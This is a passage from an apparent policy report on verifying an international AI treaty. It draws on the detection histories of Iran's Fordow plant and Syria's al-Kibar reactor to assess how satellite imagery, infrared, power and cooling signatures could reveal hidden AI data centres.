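Iran maintained that it had told the IAEA about Fordow earlier than it had to. According to The Guardian's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, Iran argued that a plant is not nuclear until uranium gas enters its centrifuges, so it had to give notice only six months before that. This had been the rule until 2003, when Iran accepted a stricter one known as modified Code 3.1. In March 2007 Iran announced that it would go back to the old rule.

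The IAEA replied that a state cannot withdraw from such an arrangement on its own. Iran was therefore still bound by it and should have reported its decision to build the plant at the time, even if it made that decision in the second half of 2007, as it said. In a November 2009 resolution, the agency's board agreed that the late notice was inconsistent with Iran's obligations (United Nations, 2009). The construction also breached Security Council resolutions, which since 2006 had required Iran to suspend all enrichment work.

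The White House also argued that if construction had begun before March 2007, Iran would have been in violation even on its own reading of the rules. Commercial images could not prove a start before March, because they only placed it between 10 June 2006 and 17 June 2007, a period that includes the date of Iran's announcement. But Brannan found so much material on site in the June 2007 image that work must have been under way for at least several weeks, which contradicted Iran's claim that construction had started in the second half of 2007.

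An AI treaty would have to specify when a state must report a data centre. If the duty began only when the chips were due to arrive, a state could legally finish the building, power supply and cooling in secret. If it then broke the treaty, it could finish a forbidden run on the reference cluster within about a month. If states had to report the decision to build, the secret construction would itself be a violation, and inspectors would have far longer to find it.

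Iran kept Fordow after it was discovered, put it under safeguards and began enriching uranium there in December 2011. A 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, stopped enrichment at the site. Iran resumed enrichment after the United States left the agreement in 2018. Because the plant was no longer secret, inspectors could find particles there in early 2023 that were enriched to 83.7 per cent, close to weapons grade.

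### What concealment left behind

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages and computer files on Iran's past nuclear weapons work. The archive included a photograph of support buildings for a project called Al Ghadir. In *Summary of Report*, Albright, Pabian and Stricker identify the project as Fordow and date the photograph to 2004 or earlier. They say the project belonged to the Amad Plan, Iran's programme in the early 2000s to make five nuclear weapons that missiles could carry. The Institute for Science and International Security says a schematic in the archive also matches the plant's entrances and expected layout.

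Iran calls the archive a fabrication, and Israel chose which parts outsiders could see. But the IAEA later found uranium traces at places the documents had pointed to, which makes it hard to believe that the whole archive was forged. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Mossad files show underground Iran nuke facility older than admitted* reported that the archive material puts the start of construction as early as 2002, five years before the date Iran had given.

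If that is right, the pictures from 2004 already showed the future enrichment plant. In 2009 Brannan judged that the early tunnels were probably an ordinary military facility that Iran later converted. This was a sensible inference from the images, but it now looks mistaken, even though Brannan was a specialist who already knew the site was an enrichment plant.

The earlier date also lengthens the detection lag, the time between the start of a hidden project and its identification by another state. The West reached "high confidence" in early 2009, so the lag was less than two years if the project began in late 2007, as Iran said, but six or seven years if it began in 2002.

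Even a careful clean-up can leave uranium behind. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran, and was clearing it out. IAEA inspectors took samples there in February 2019, after the containers had gone. They found particles of processed natural uranium and, after further analysis, some slightly enriched particles. Iran never gave an explanation that the agency accepted. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that from 2009 to 2018 the warehouse had stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from an undeclared programme.

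Iran had months to clean the buildings at both Kalaye Electric and Turquzabad and failed to remove every trace. But the samples were useful only because somebody had told the inspectors where to go. They also came late, revealing activities up to a decade old at Turquzabad. Chips do not leave particles behind, so inspectors who reached an empty data centre would depend much more on records and witnesses.

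The Institute for Science and International Security (2020) suggests that the exposure of Fordow may also have prompted Iran to clean up another site, a workshop near Tehran that had been part of the Amad Plan. The workshop was identified from the archive, and Iran seems to have gutted it in 2010 or 2011.

### The strikes and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the inspection never took place. The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. In a confidential report of November 2026, the agency said it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex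 at Isfahan that was among the targets.

Iran has not allowed inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In June 2026 the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But Grossi said that by mid-September inspectors had had virtually no access for six months (Israel National News' *IAEA*, 2026).

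Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that the only inspections in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting were at Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear power plant. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief said that the country had no IAEA inspectors and would rebuild its damaged installations, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV in *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

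The biggest unknown is the enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began. That contains some 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten of the agency's significant quantities, and Iran has already done most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade. Grossi said in March 2026 that a significant amount was probably in the Isfahan tunnels, but nobody has been able to check. Iran has covered the tunnel entrances with soil, according to satellite images described in Israel National News' *New satellite footage shows Iran taking steps to protect Isfahan nuclear site*. The soil protects whatever is inside, but Iran would have to dig through it to bring out anything large, and satellites would probably see the digging.

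Another suspect site is Pickaxe Mountain, about a mile south of Natanz. After a fire at Natanz in 2020, probably caused by sabotage, Iran said it would build a new hall for assembling centrifuges inside a mountain nearby. Rodgers's *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity* compares images from 30 June and 30 September 2025. In those three months, Iran had put a security wall around the whole site, extended two of the tunnel entrances and begun covering them with gravel and sand.

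Rodgers suggests that Iran may be finishing the assembly hall, moving other work there such as metal processing, or building a secret enrichment plant. When asked about the site that September, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that satellite images could not show what was happening inside and that IAEA inspectors should go and see. He was right about the images, but Iran has kept the inspectors out.

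Albright and Brannan (2007) reported earlier tunnelling in this area in *New Tunnel Construction at Mountain Adjacent to the Natanz Enrichment Complex*. They could not clearly see any entrances, but noticed two new roads leading up a mountainside. Nineteen years later, analysts have sharper images, but as at Fordow, they can follow the digging closely and still not learn what it is for.

### Whether bombing made the programme harder to watch

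The Strategist's *Unintended consequence*, written soon after the American strikes, argues that bombing Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan meant losing a valuable source of information. Inspectors could visit these fixed sites, satellites could photograph them and spies could penetrate them. If Iran rebuilt in smaller, scattered places, each of these methods would work less well. Foreign agencies would also find it harder to recruit scientists or intercept their communications once the scientists had moved to unknown sites.

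Events since then support much of this. Before the strikes the IAEA could count the 60 per cent uranium, and now it cannot say where the uranium is. In November four Western governments told the IAEA's board that the agency had lost track of the stock for a year and a half. They blamed Iran, saying that no technical obstacle prevented a visit, and Iran is responsible for refusing one. But a government whose nuclear sites have just been attacked will predictably hesitate to show inspectors what survived and where.

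However, monitoring had already been getting worse, as Iran had restricted inspections since 2021 while enriching uranium to higher levels. Continued monitoring without an attack might have meant watching Iran approach a bomb. The bombing also set the programme back, and Rodgers saw virtually no activity at the three sites in the months afterwards. Israel said it had killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists, and the precision of the attacks suggests that its spies had penetrated the programme deeply. Some of those spies may still be in place, although Iran arrested more than 700 people on accusations of spying for Israel within days of the ceasefire.

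The critics were right about monitoring, because outsiders know much less about Iran's programme than they did in early June 2025. The world is safer only if the damage to the programme outweighs that loss, and nobody can judge this properly without knowing where the uranium is. Similarly, a state that bombed a secret data centre could destroy the chips in the building but would not know whether someone had already moved a copy of the trained model elsewhere.

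## How Syria disguised the al-Kibar reactor as an ordinary building

Syria put a nuclear reactor in a plain square building in its eastern desert, less than a kilometre from the Euphrates, rather than under a mountain, where Iran put its secret plant. Satellites could photograph the building, and American analysts noticed it in 2005 or 2006. They could not tell what it was for until the spring of 2007, when photographs taken inside showed them the reactor.

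### The reactor and the North Korean help

Plutonium can be used in a bomb instead of highly enriched uranium. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. The al-Kibar reactor used graphite to slow the neutrons and carbon dioxide gas to carry away the heat. This design runs on natural uranium, so Syria did not need an enrichment plant like the ones Iraq and Iran had tried to hide.

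North Korea has a reactor of the same type at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, where it makes plutonium for bombs. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, reports in *Hayden Sticks to Al Kibar Size Estimate* that Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, said the Syrian reactor would have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Lewis thought this a stretch, because the CIA's own figure for Yongbyon was about 6 kilograms a year. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, is 8 kilograms.

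The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) is the fullest official account of the project. It dates nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea to about 1997 and the start of construction to about 2001. Senior staff from North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex visited Syria several times before construction began. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site, and in 2006 a cargo from North Korea probably went to al-Kibar. The U.S. officials said North Korea wanted cash in return.

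Much of the case that North Korea helped design the reactor rested on its resemblance to North Korea's own, a type no other country had built in 35 years. But a reporter at the briefing pointed out that the design went back to Calder Hall, a British plant from the 1950s, and had long been available, so Syria might have needed less help than Washington supposed. The officials replied that they had ten years of other evidence.

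### The missing signs

Analysts searching satellite pictures for a reactor look for the things it needs, such as a cooling system, ventilation and a large electricity supply. None of these was visible at al-Kibar.

The builders finished the main hall first, with a stepped outline much like Yongbyon's. They then hid that outline behind thin outer walls and a light roof, which made the building look like a box. It stood in a canyon, and an earth bank blocked the view from the canyon floor. *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008), which reprints a Washington Post story on a study by Albright and Brannan, adds that the building looked small and shallow from the air but stood over chambers tens of metres deep, with space for the reactor, a reserve water tank and pools for used fuel.

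Al-Kibar was designed to release its heat into the Euphrates rather than through cooling towers, which many reactors use and which are easy to spot. Pipes ran from the river up the canyon to an underground tank. Pumps would send water from the tank through the heat exchangers, and another pipe would return the hot water to the river. Once the pipes were buried, little was visible except a small pump house on the bank.

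Yongbyon also has a tall stack that releases carbon dioxide from the reactor. James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, had said that the Syrian building could not be a nearly finished reactor because it had no stack. He admits in *Syria's Short Stack* (Acton 2008) that he was wrong. His reasoning was sound for a reactor that nobody was trying to hide, but American government experts had concluded that air entered the Syrian building through louvres along one wall, and that Syria could have pushed a pipe or a small stack up through the false roof after the reactor started.

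The site had no visible power lines. Albright and Brannan thought Syria had buried the supply cables in trenches, which made the site look less important. But once American analysts knew from other evidence that the building held a reactor, the lack of outgoing lines and switching equipment helped to show that the reactor was not meant to generate electricity.

Syria also left the site without guards or nearby air defences, according to *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019). After Israel bombed the site, President Bashar al-Assad cited this as evidence of its innocence, telling the BBC that it had not had "any protection, any air defence" (al-bab, *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities*, 2026). American analysts had reasoned in much the same way about Tarmiya. Leaving a reactor undefended makes sense only if its owner expects nobody to find it, because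 it also leaves the reactor exposed to attack.

Syria never had to disguise a working reactor. The reactor at Yongbyon produces about 25 megawatts of heat, according to NTI, and a similar amount released into the Euphrates might have been visible in infrared images. The reference cluster would have to release about five times as much, since almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

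### How the building was identified

In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned of contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials. Analysts then reviewed older reports and found signs of such contacts from about 1997. By 2003 they judged that the dealings were probably nuclear, but did not know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria.

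American analysts searched satellite images of the region only then, and they found the large unidentified building near al-Kibar, already complete from the outside. The only good earlier pictures in the archive showed it looking much the same, so the United States had missed the period when its shape would have revealed that it was a reactor. Ogle Earth (2008), a blog about satellite imagery, noted that this contradicted press reports that Washington had been watching the site since 2001.

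Lewis has wondered whether a Syrian review might conclude that the North Koreans had compromised the project's secrecy while providing help that Syria could have got less conspicuously elsewhere. The American chronology gives this some support, because the visitors from Yongbyon attracted attention years before anyone noticed the building. Without them, there would have been no obvious reason to search that stretch of desert.

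Israel was also investigating. Oleson's account starts in December 2003, when Libya's secret nuclear programme took Israeli intelligence leaders by surprise, and also mentions an Iranian defector. In the spring of 2007 Israel gave the CIA dozens of photographs taken with hand-held cameras inside and outside the building. They covered several stages of construction, and showed the reactor's steel liner before workers installed it and the pattern of control-rod and fuel tubes in the top of the vessel. At the 2008 briefing, American officials would not say whether the pictures came from another country. According to later press accounts, Israeli agents copied them from a Syrian official's computer. If so, this was partly a success for hacking, but the official American account omits the method.

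Photographs like these could have been forgeries, as the Niger uranium papers had been, or pictures of another reactor, perhaps in North Korea. American analysts therefore compared them with their own satellite images and found that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. For example, they followed a crawl space in an interior photograph to a wall, then to a window with a ventilation duct running through it. The view from above showed the same duct coming out of the same window, which linked the reactor in the photographs to the building in the desert.

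They also considered other explanations for the building. A conventional power station would have needed turbines and fuel storage, and a water-treatment or irrigation works would have needed pipes leading away from the site. Another possibility was that North Korea was building the reactor for itself, to replace Yongbyon, which it had promised to shut down. None of these fitted the evidence as well as a Syrian reactor did.

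In a speech reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), Hayden credits a foreign partner with first identifying the reactor but says the CIA would soon have worked it out anyway. Its analysts had already marked the building as suspicious, and in the spring of 2007 Syria laid pipes to the Euphrates for a massive cooling system. Lewis, who posted the speech, distrusts accounts that make the agency look so good.

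Hayden's claim has some merit. Two outside analysts, Albright and Brannan, identified the building in a commercial image taken on 10 August 2007, and their report, *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria* (2007), suggested that the pump station might supply a reactor with cooling water. But they already knew that Israel had bombed something in Syria, and they still needed an extensive search. Other experts were unconvinced even after the raid. Waiting for the pipes would also have left the CIA very little time. Syria finished the pipeline and pump house in early August, after which American officials thought that the reactor could start at any moment, although weeks or months of testing were likely.

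Satellite imagery confirmed a suspicion from other sources, mainly human ones and perhaps a hacked computer. It was still indispensable, because without it nobody could have shown where the photographs were taken. But the images the United States had collected before 2007 did not reveal the reactor, which Syria had been building for about six years.

### High confidence in the reactor, low confidence in the bomb

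The intelligence agencies gave President George W. Bush four conclusions and their level of confidence in each. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade. They had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build the reactor, and this confidence rose after the strike. They had low confidence that the plutonium was for a weapons programme.

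The officials who briefed reporters in April 2008 insisted that they believed the reactor was for weapons. They inferred this because they could think of no other use for it and doubted that Syria would have taken on the expense and political risk for anything less. But they had found no reprocessing plant near al-Kibar, whereas Yongbyon has one close to its reactor, and they had detected no work on a weapon. They also could not tell reporters where Syria would get fuel for the reactor. When a reporter said that the reactor made no sense without reprocessing, one of the officials agreed.

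One official attributed the distinction between evidence and assessment to lessons from "previous experience", presumably in Iraq. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, was less careful. It said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, which few readers would have taken to mean low confidence. A treaty monitor who found a secret hall full of AI chips would similarly know what the building contained without necessarily knowing what it was for.

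### The strike and the lost evidence

The Bush administration had considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to get the reactor dismantled. Israel saw the reactor as a threat to its existence and did not ask for American approval. Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, eight Israeli aircraft jammed Syria's air defences and dropped 17 tons of explosives on the building. American officials believed the reactor had not yet received any fuel.

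Israel said nothing about the raid, and Syria complained only that its airspace had been violated. The US government briefed 22 members of Congress but told the public nothing for seven months, because it feared that Assad would feel obliged to retaliate if the story came out.

Syria used those months to get rid of the evidence. Workers covered the wreck with tarpaulins, did much of the work at night and cut openings in the building, probably to remove heavy equipment. On 10 October they blew up what was left. By the end of the month they had levelled the site, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010). They later put up a metal building there and began laying a pipeline from the old pumping system to a water-treatment plant, which gave the pumps an innocent purpose.

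The demolition helped convince the Americans that the building had been a reactor. It stripped away the light walls and exposed the heavily reinforced concrete inside, including the reactor vessel and the heat exchanger rooms, where the photographs had led analysts to expect them. But it badly hindered inspectors, because the IAEA received the American information only in April 2008, when there was no building left to inspect.

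Syria allowed one visit, on 23 June 2008. Samples from the site contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli bombs, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. This was hard to believe, since uranium munitions normally use depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The particles showed that somebody had brought processed uranium to a place where Syria said there had been no nuclear activity, but they did not prove that there had been a reactor.

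Syria refused further cooperation for years. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. This was the agency's first official judgement on the matter, RFE/RL reported. The IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council the following month.

At Fordow, by contrast, the IAEA got the Western evidence while the plant was still intact. Syria might well have kept inspectors out even if the IAEA had been given such evidence before the bombing, but Israel bombed the reactor and then said nothing, which gave Assad a reason and the time to destroy the evidence.

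### What access since 2024 has shown

The IAEA took samples from three locations connected with the reactor in 2024, before rebels overthrew Assad that December. At one of them it found many particles of processed natural uranium, some of a kind left by converting uranium ore concentrate into oxide, according to Arms Control Today (2025). In June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised inspectors unrestricted access.

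On 17 July 2026 the new government wrote to the IAEA about a store of nuclear material at a site Syria had never declared. Grossi visited that site and al-Kibar, where excavation was under way, in August. Before the visit, American officials had said the material was yellowcake, a refined form of uranium ore (Davenport 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Inspectors instead found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in finished fuel rods (Murphy 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*), and Syria had made the fuel itself.

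This answers the question officials could not answer in 2008. A reactor of Yongbyon's size holds about 50 tonnes of uranium, so Syria already had enough for a first load, and the strike on the reactor had not damaged the fuel. Ynetnews reported that the Institute for Science and International Security had identified a suspected uranium conversion plant at Marj as-Sultan years earlier. But inspectors could not account for the fuel until a new government offered to show it.

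The excavation at al-Kibar uncovered cooling equipment that the IAEA considers consistent with a reactor. Syria had not removed the equipment but had buried it well enough to hide it from inspectors for 18 years. Grossi said the reactor had been "almost completed" and that the old government may have set off explosions at the site to obstruct an investigation (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

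The evidence about weapons is stronger than it was in 2008, but it is still incomplete. The IAEA linked one of the other locations to "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). If Syria planned to separate plutonium, the American officials were probably right about the reactor's purpose, and also right to admit that they had little evidence for it. The agency has not said that Syria ever operated a reprocessing plant or separated any plutonium, according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets*.

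IAEA chief Grossi called the reactor a very serious proliferation concern but said that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). The Institute for Science and International Security complained that the agency's report left out the full extent of the reprocessing project and of North Korea's role. Two days after Grossi spoke, the IAEA's board voted unanimously to end the investigation (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe*).

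## What an AI cluster shows from outside

Syria never switched its reactor on, so nobody found out whether the Euphrates could have hidden the heat. An AI cluster has to run to be useful, and the reference cluster would give off about 130 megawatts of heat continuously throughout a training run. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a similar total of about 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100 chips and the rest of the equipment, of which the chips alone account for about 70.

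Arms control specialists call any observable trace of an activity a signature. The cluster's power use and waste heat are signatures, and both are far larger than those of a modern uranium enrichment plant. But many ordinary industrial sites have them too.

### The cluster beside a centrifuge plant

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp argues that the properties of gas centrifuges make a secret programme enormously difficult to detect. In *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Milan quotes Kemp's description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

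*Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* estimates that a plant of 1,000 centrifuges draws about 200 kilowatts and covers about 500 square metres. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. A P-2, an older centrifuge design, performs about 5 of these units a year, so 1,000 of them perform about 5,000, roughly enough to make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium.

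| | Centrifuge plant, one bomb a year | Reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.2 megawatts | 130 megawatts |
| Floor area | 500 square metres | 20,000 square metres |
| Power per square metre | 0.4 kilowatts | 6.5 kilowatts |

The cluster's floor area comes from scaling up an estimate in Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that 10,000 H100e would fit in about 2,000 square metres. Real sites of both kinds can be much bigger. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) gives dimensions for North Korea's second centrifuge hall that add up to about 120 metres by 15. Even so, the cluster uses about 650 times as much power as the small centrifuge plant, and far more per square metre.

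Enrichment once needed power on that scale. In a lecture at MIT, Kemp described K-25, an American plant from the end of the Manhattan Project that covered 44 acres and used three times as much electricity as Detroit. It could make enough uranium for 20 bombs a year. About 2,500 modern centrifuges could do the same work in a space the size of a school gymnasium, using as much electricity as an office building. An AI cluster's power needs are closer to those of K-25 or Iraq's Tarmiya than to those of Fordow.

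A cluster's power use makes it easier to see but not necessarily easier to identify, because other industrial sites also use a lot of power. An analyst who finds an unexplained load of 130 megawatts may have found a data centre, a metal smelter or a bitcoin mine. Enriched uranium is uncommon in industry, so a few particles at Kalaye Electric were enough to disprove Iran's account of the workshop.

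However, the uranium helps detection only at close range. Centrifuges operate below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and very little uranium leaks out. Kemp says the United States took 34 years to conclude officially that the Soviet Union had centrifuge plants, even though it watched no country more closely. A hidden AI cluster would give a distant observer much more evidence.

### Construction

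Even coarse satellite images can track the construction of a large building. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images in which each pixel covers ten metres on the ground. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group uses these images to work out when land was cleared and roofs were completed at AI data centres.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports a test of how much a trained analyst can learn about data centres from satellite images. One of its two cases was a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, with a planned capacity of 100 megawatts and a footprint of 100,000 square metres. Images showed two fenced construction yards there in May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but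 an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

The images were more reliable than the company's press releases, but the analyst already knew what Khazna was building. In May 2024 nothing distinguished those two yards from any other building site, and there was a housing development next door.

Data centres typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Construction therefore gives observers much more time than a forbidden run, which the reference cluster could complete in a month. The early stages are also the most informative, because the layout of the foundations can indicate how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold. Once the roof is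 on, there may be little to see except parked cars, a problem American analysts also had at al-Kibar.

A state could avoid much of this by putting its chips in an existing building. Warehouses resemble data centres because they are also large, plain and flat-roofed. The analyst's rule of thumb is that a building surrounded only by loading areas and lorries is probably a warehouse, whereas a data centre has power and cooling equipment nearby.

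### Grid connections and generators

Substations, which step high-voltage electricity down for local use, are usually recognisable in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. In the United States they are usually grey concrete lots full of transformers and metal frames. In China they are often inside rectangular buildings, but cables still come out of the buildings. Burying the cables can hide them too, as at Tarmiya.

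A site with its own power station needs no large grid connection, but analysts can recognise its other equipment. Gas turbines have cylindrical exhaust stacks and large air inlets, and they usually stand in rows. Most data centres also have rows of backup diesel generators along their outer walls.

Aerial photographs have already exposed a breach of air pollution rules at an AI data centre. In 2024, xAI obtained permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. In April 2025, photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images could also have revealed the breach. This matters for a treaty because a government can bar foreign aircraft from its airspace but cannot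 stop satellites from passing over.

The size of a substation gives a rough idea of how much power a site can receive. At Colossus, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation. The analyst assumed that a second substation of about the same size could supply as much, and the utility's later statements supported this. Pictures of a substation cannot show how much power the site uses.

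Electricity records would be better evidence. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices to measure activity on the grid. They think a reasonably accurate measurement of a site's energy use could give an approximate number of computing operations, but only precisely enough to catch large violations. A suspected state would have no reason to hand over its records, and a data centre built inside a power station might never appear in them as a separate customer.

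The pattern of power use is not distinctive either. Data centres draw a fairly constant load day and night, unlike offices, but Koopmanschap and Barten list many other steady users, including smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories. The closest match is cryptocurrency mining, which also runs computers continuously. The US government has identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The largest have capacities of up to 500 megawatts, almost four times the load of the reference cluster.

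### Cooling equipment

Cooling equipment is the most useful clue, because its size depends on how much heat the computers produce. Modern AI data centres need so much cooling that the equipment usually stands on the roof or around the building. Cooling towers have a few large fans, each several feet across. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans, and counting them requires images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

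Epoch AI uses the fans to estimate a site's power. Its researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how cooling capacity depends on the type of unit, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electricity that goes to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. To get the power of the whole facility, they multiply by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and usually by 1.4 for everyone else.

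One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these features. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion.

Most estimates are less exact. Depending on how the operator runs the equipment, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the estimate based on its specifications. In practice, Epoch believes that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An analyst could therefore estimate a 130-megawatt site at anywhere from 93 to 182 megawatts. This would be accurate enough to decide whether to inspect a building, but not to determine whether its owner had slightly exceeded a limit.

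Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch first estimated the capacity of a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because its researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They also have trouble with Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips get hotter, but it shows that a large cluster can lack the most useful external clue even when nobody is trying to hide the site.

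### Waste heat in infrared images

Satellites have long been able to detect the heat of large enrichment plants. *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites* (2001) examined Landsat-5 images of a gaseous diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Diffusion, the method used at K-25, requires a lot of power. The study found that, in clear weather, such images could very likely show whether a large diffusion plant was operating for most of the year. Arms Control Wonk (2015) published a Landsat 8 image in which the halls of a Chinese diffusion plant are warmer than their surroundings, and noted that a centrifuge plant would not be expected to show up.

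The reference cluster lies somewhere between the two. Landsat 8's thermal images have pixels 100 metres across, so a hall of 20,000 square metres would fill only two. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres and would cover the same roof with about 1,600 pixels. Its operator, SatVu, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that such images show when a data centre starts working, often days or weeks before the owner announces it.

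SatVu, which sells these thermal images, claims to monitor sites "regardless of weather". That is hard to accept, because thick cloud blocks infrared light. Wind can also weaken a heat signature. But the basic claim, that the images show whether cooling equipment is in use, is plausible. This would be an important addition to ordinary photographs, which show only that a site has the equipment.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because the heat is difficult to mask. They also list ways to evade detection, such as building underground or releasing the heat into a large body of water. A hot spot shows only that something is using energy. Steelworks and refineries are hot too, so infrared is most useful for checking buildings that are supposed to be cool, such as warehouses.

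### Water and fibre

Some data centres cool themselves by evaporating water. If the reference cluster shed all its heat this way, it would use roughly 4,600 tonnes of water a day, almost enough to fill two Olympic swimming pools. Supplying that much might require a visible intake, a pipeline or storage ponds, and the supply would appear in a water company's records. But farms and power stations also take large amounts of water, and a site with air-cooled chillers needs very little.

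A site beside a river or the sea can release its heat into the water instead. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, according to Teague and colleagues. That plant has a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts, 45 times the reference cluster's load, and releases the water at the surface. A smaller discharge is much harder to distinguish from natural variation. The pipes may be easier to find than the heat, as they were at al-Kibar.

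Fibre-optic cable is the weakest of these signatures. It is thin, usually buried, and common wherever there are offices or mobile phone masts. Most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips, so it stays on site if the cluster is all in one place. Outside links mainly carry data in and the finished model out, and the state could move both on storage drives instead. Fibre would be a stronger signature if the state split the run between distant sites.

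### What the surveys found, and how

Epoch AI's survey is the best public evidence of how well outsiders can map AI computing. In November 2025, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that the survey covered an estimated 15 per cent of the computing power that AI chip makers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026 it covered 44 per cent, at 86 sites. The estimate for 3 December was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

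The owners and operators of the data centres in Epoch's survey were not hiding them. Epoch learns of most data centres from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and existing databases, then looks for building, water and air-quality permits. Air-quality permits can be especially informative because backup generators pollute the air, and owners must state their number and power. For one building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six separate sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. A government with a secret cluster would publish no permits and make no announcements.

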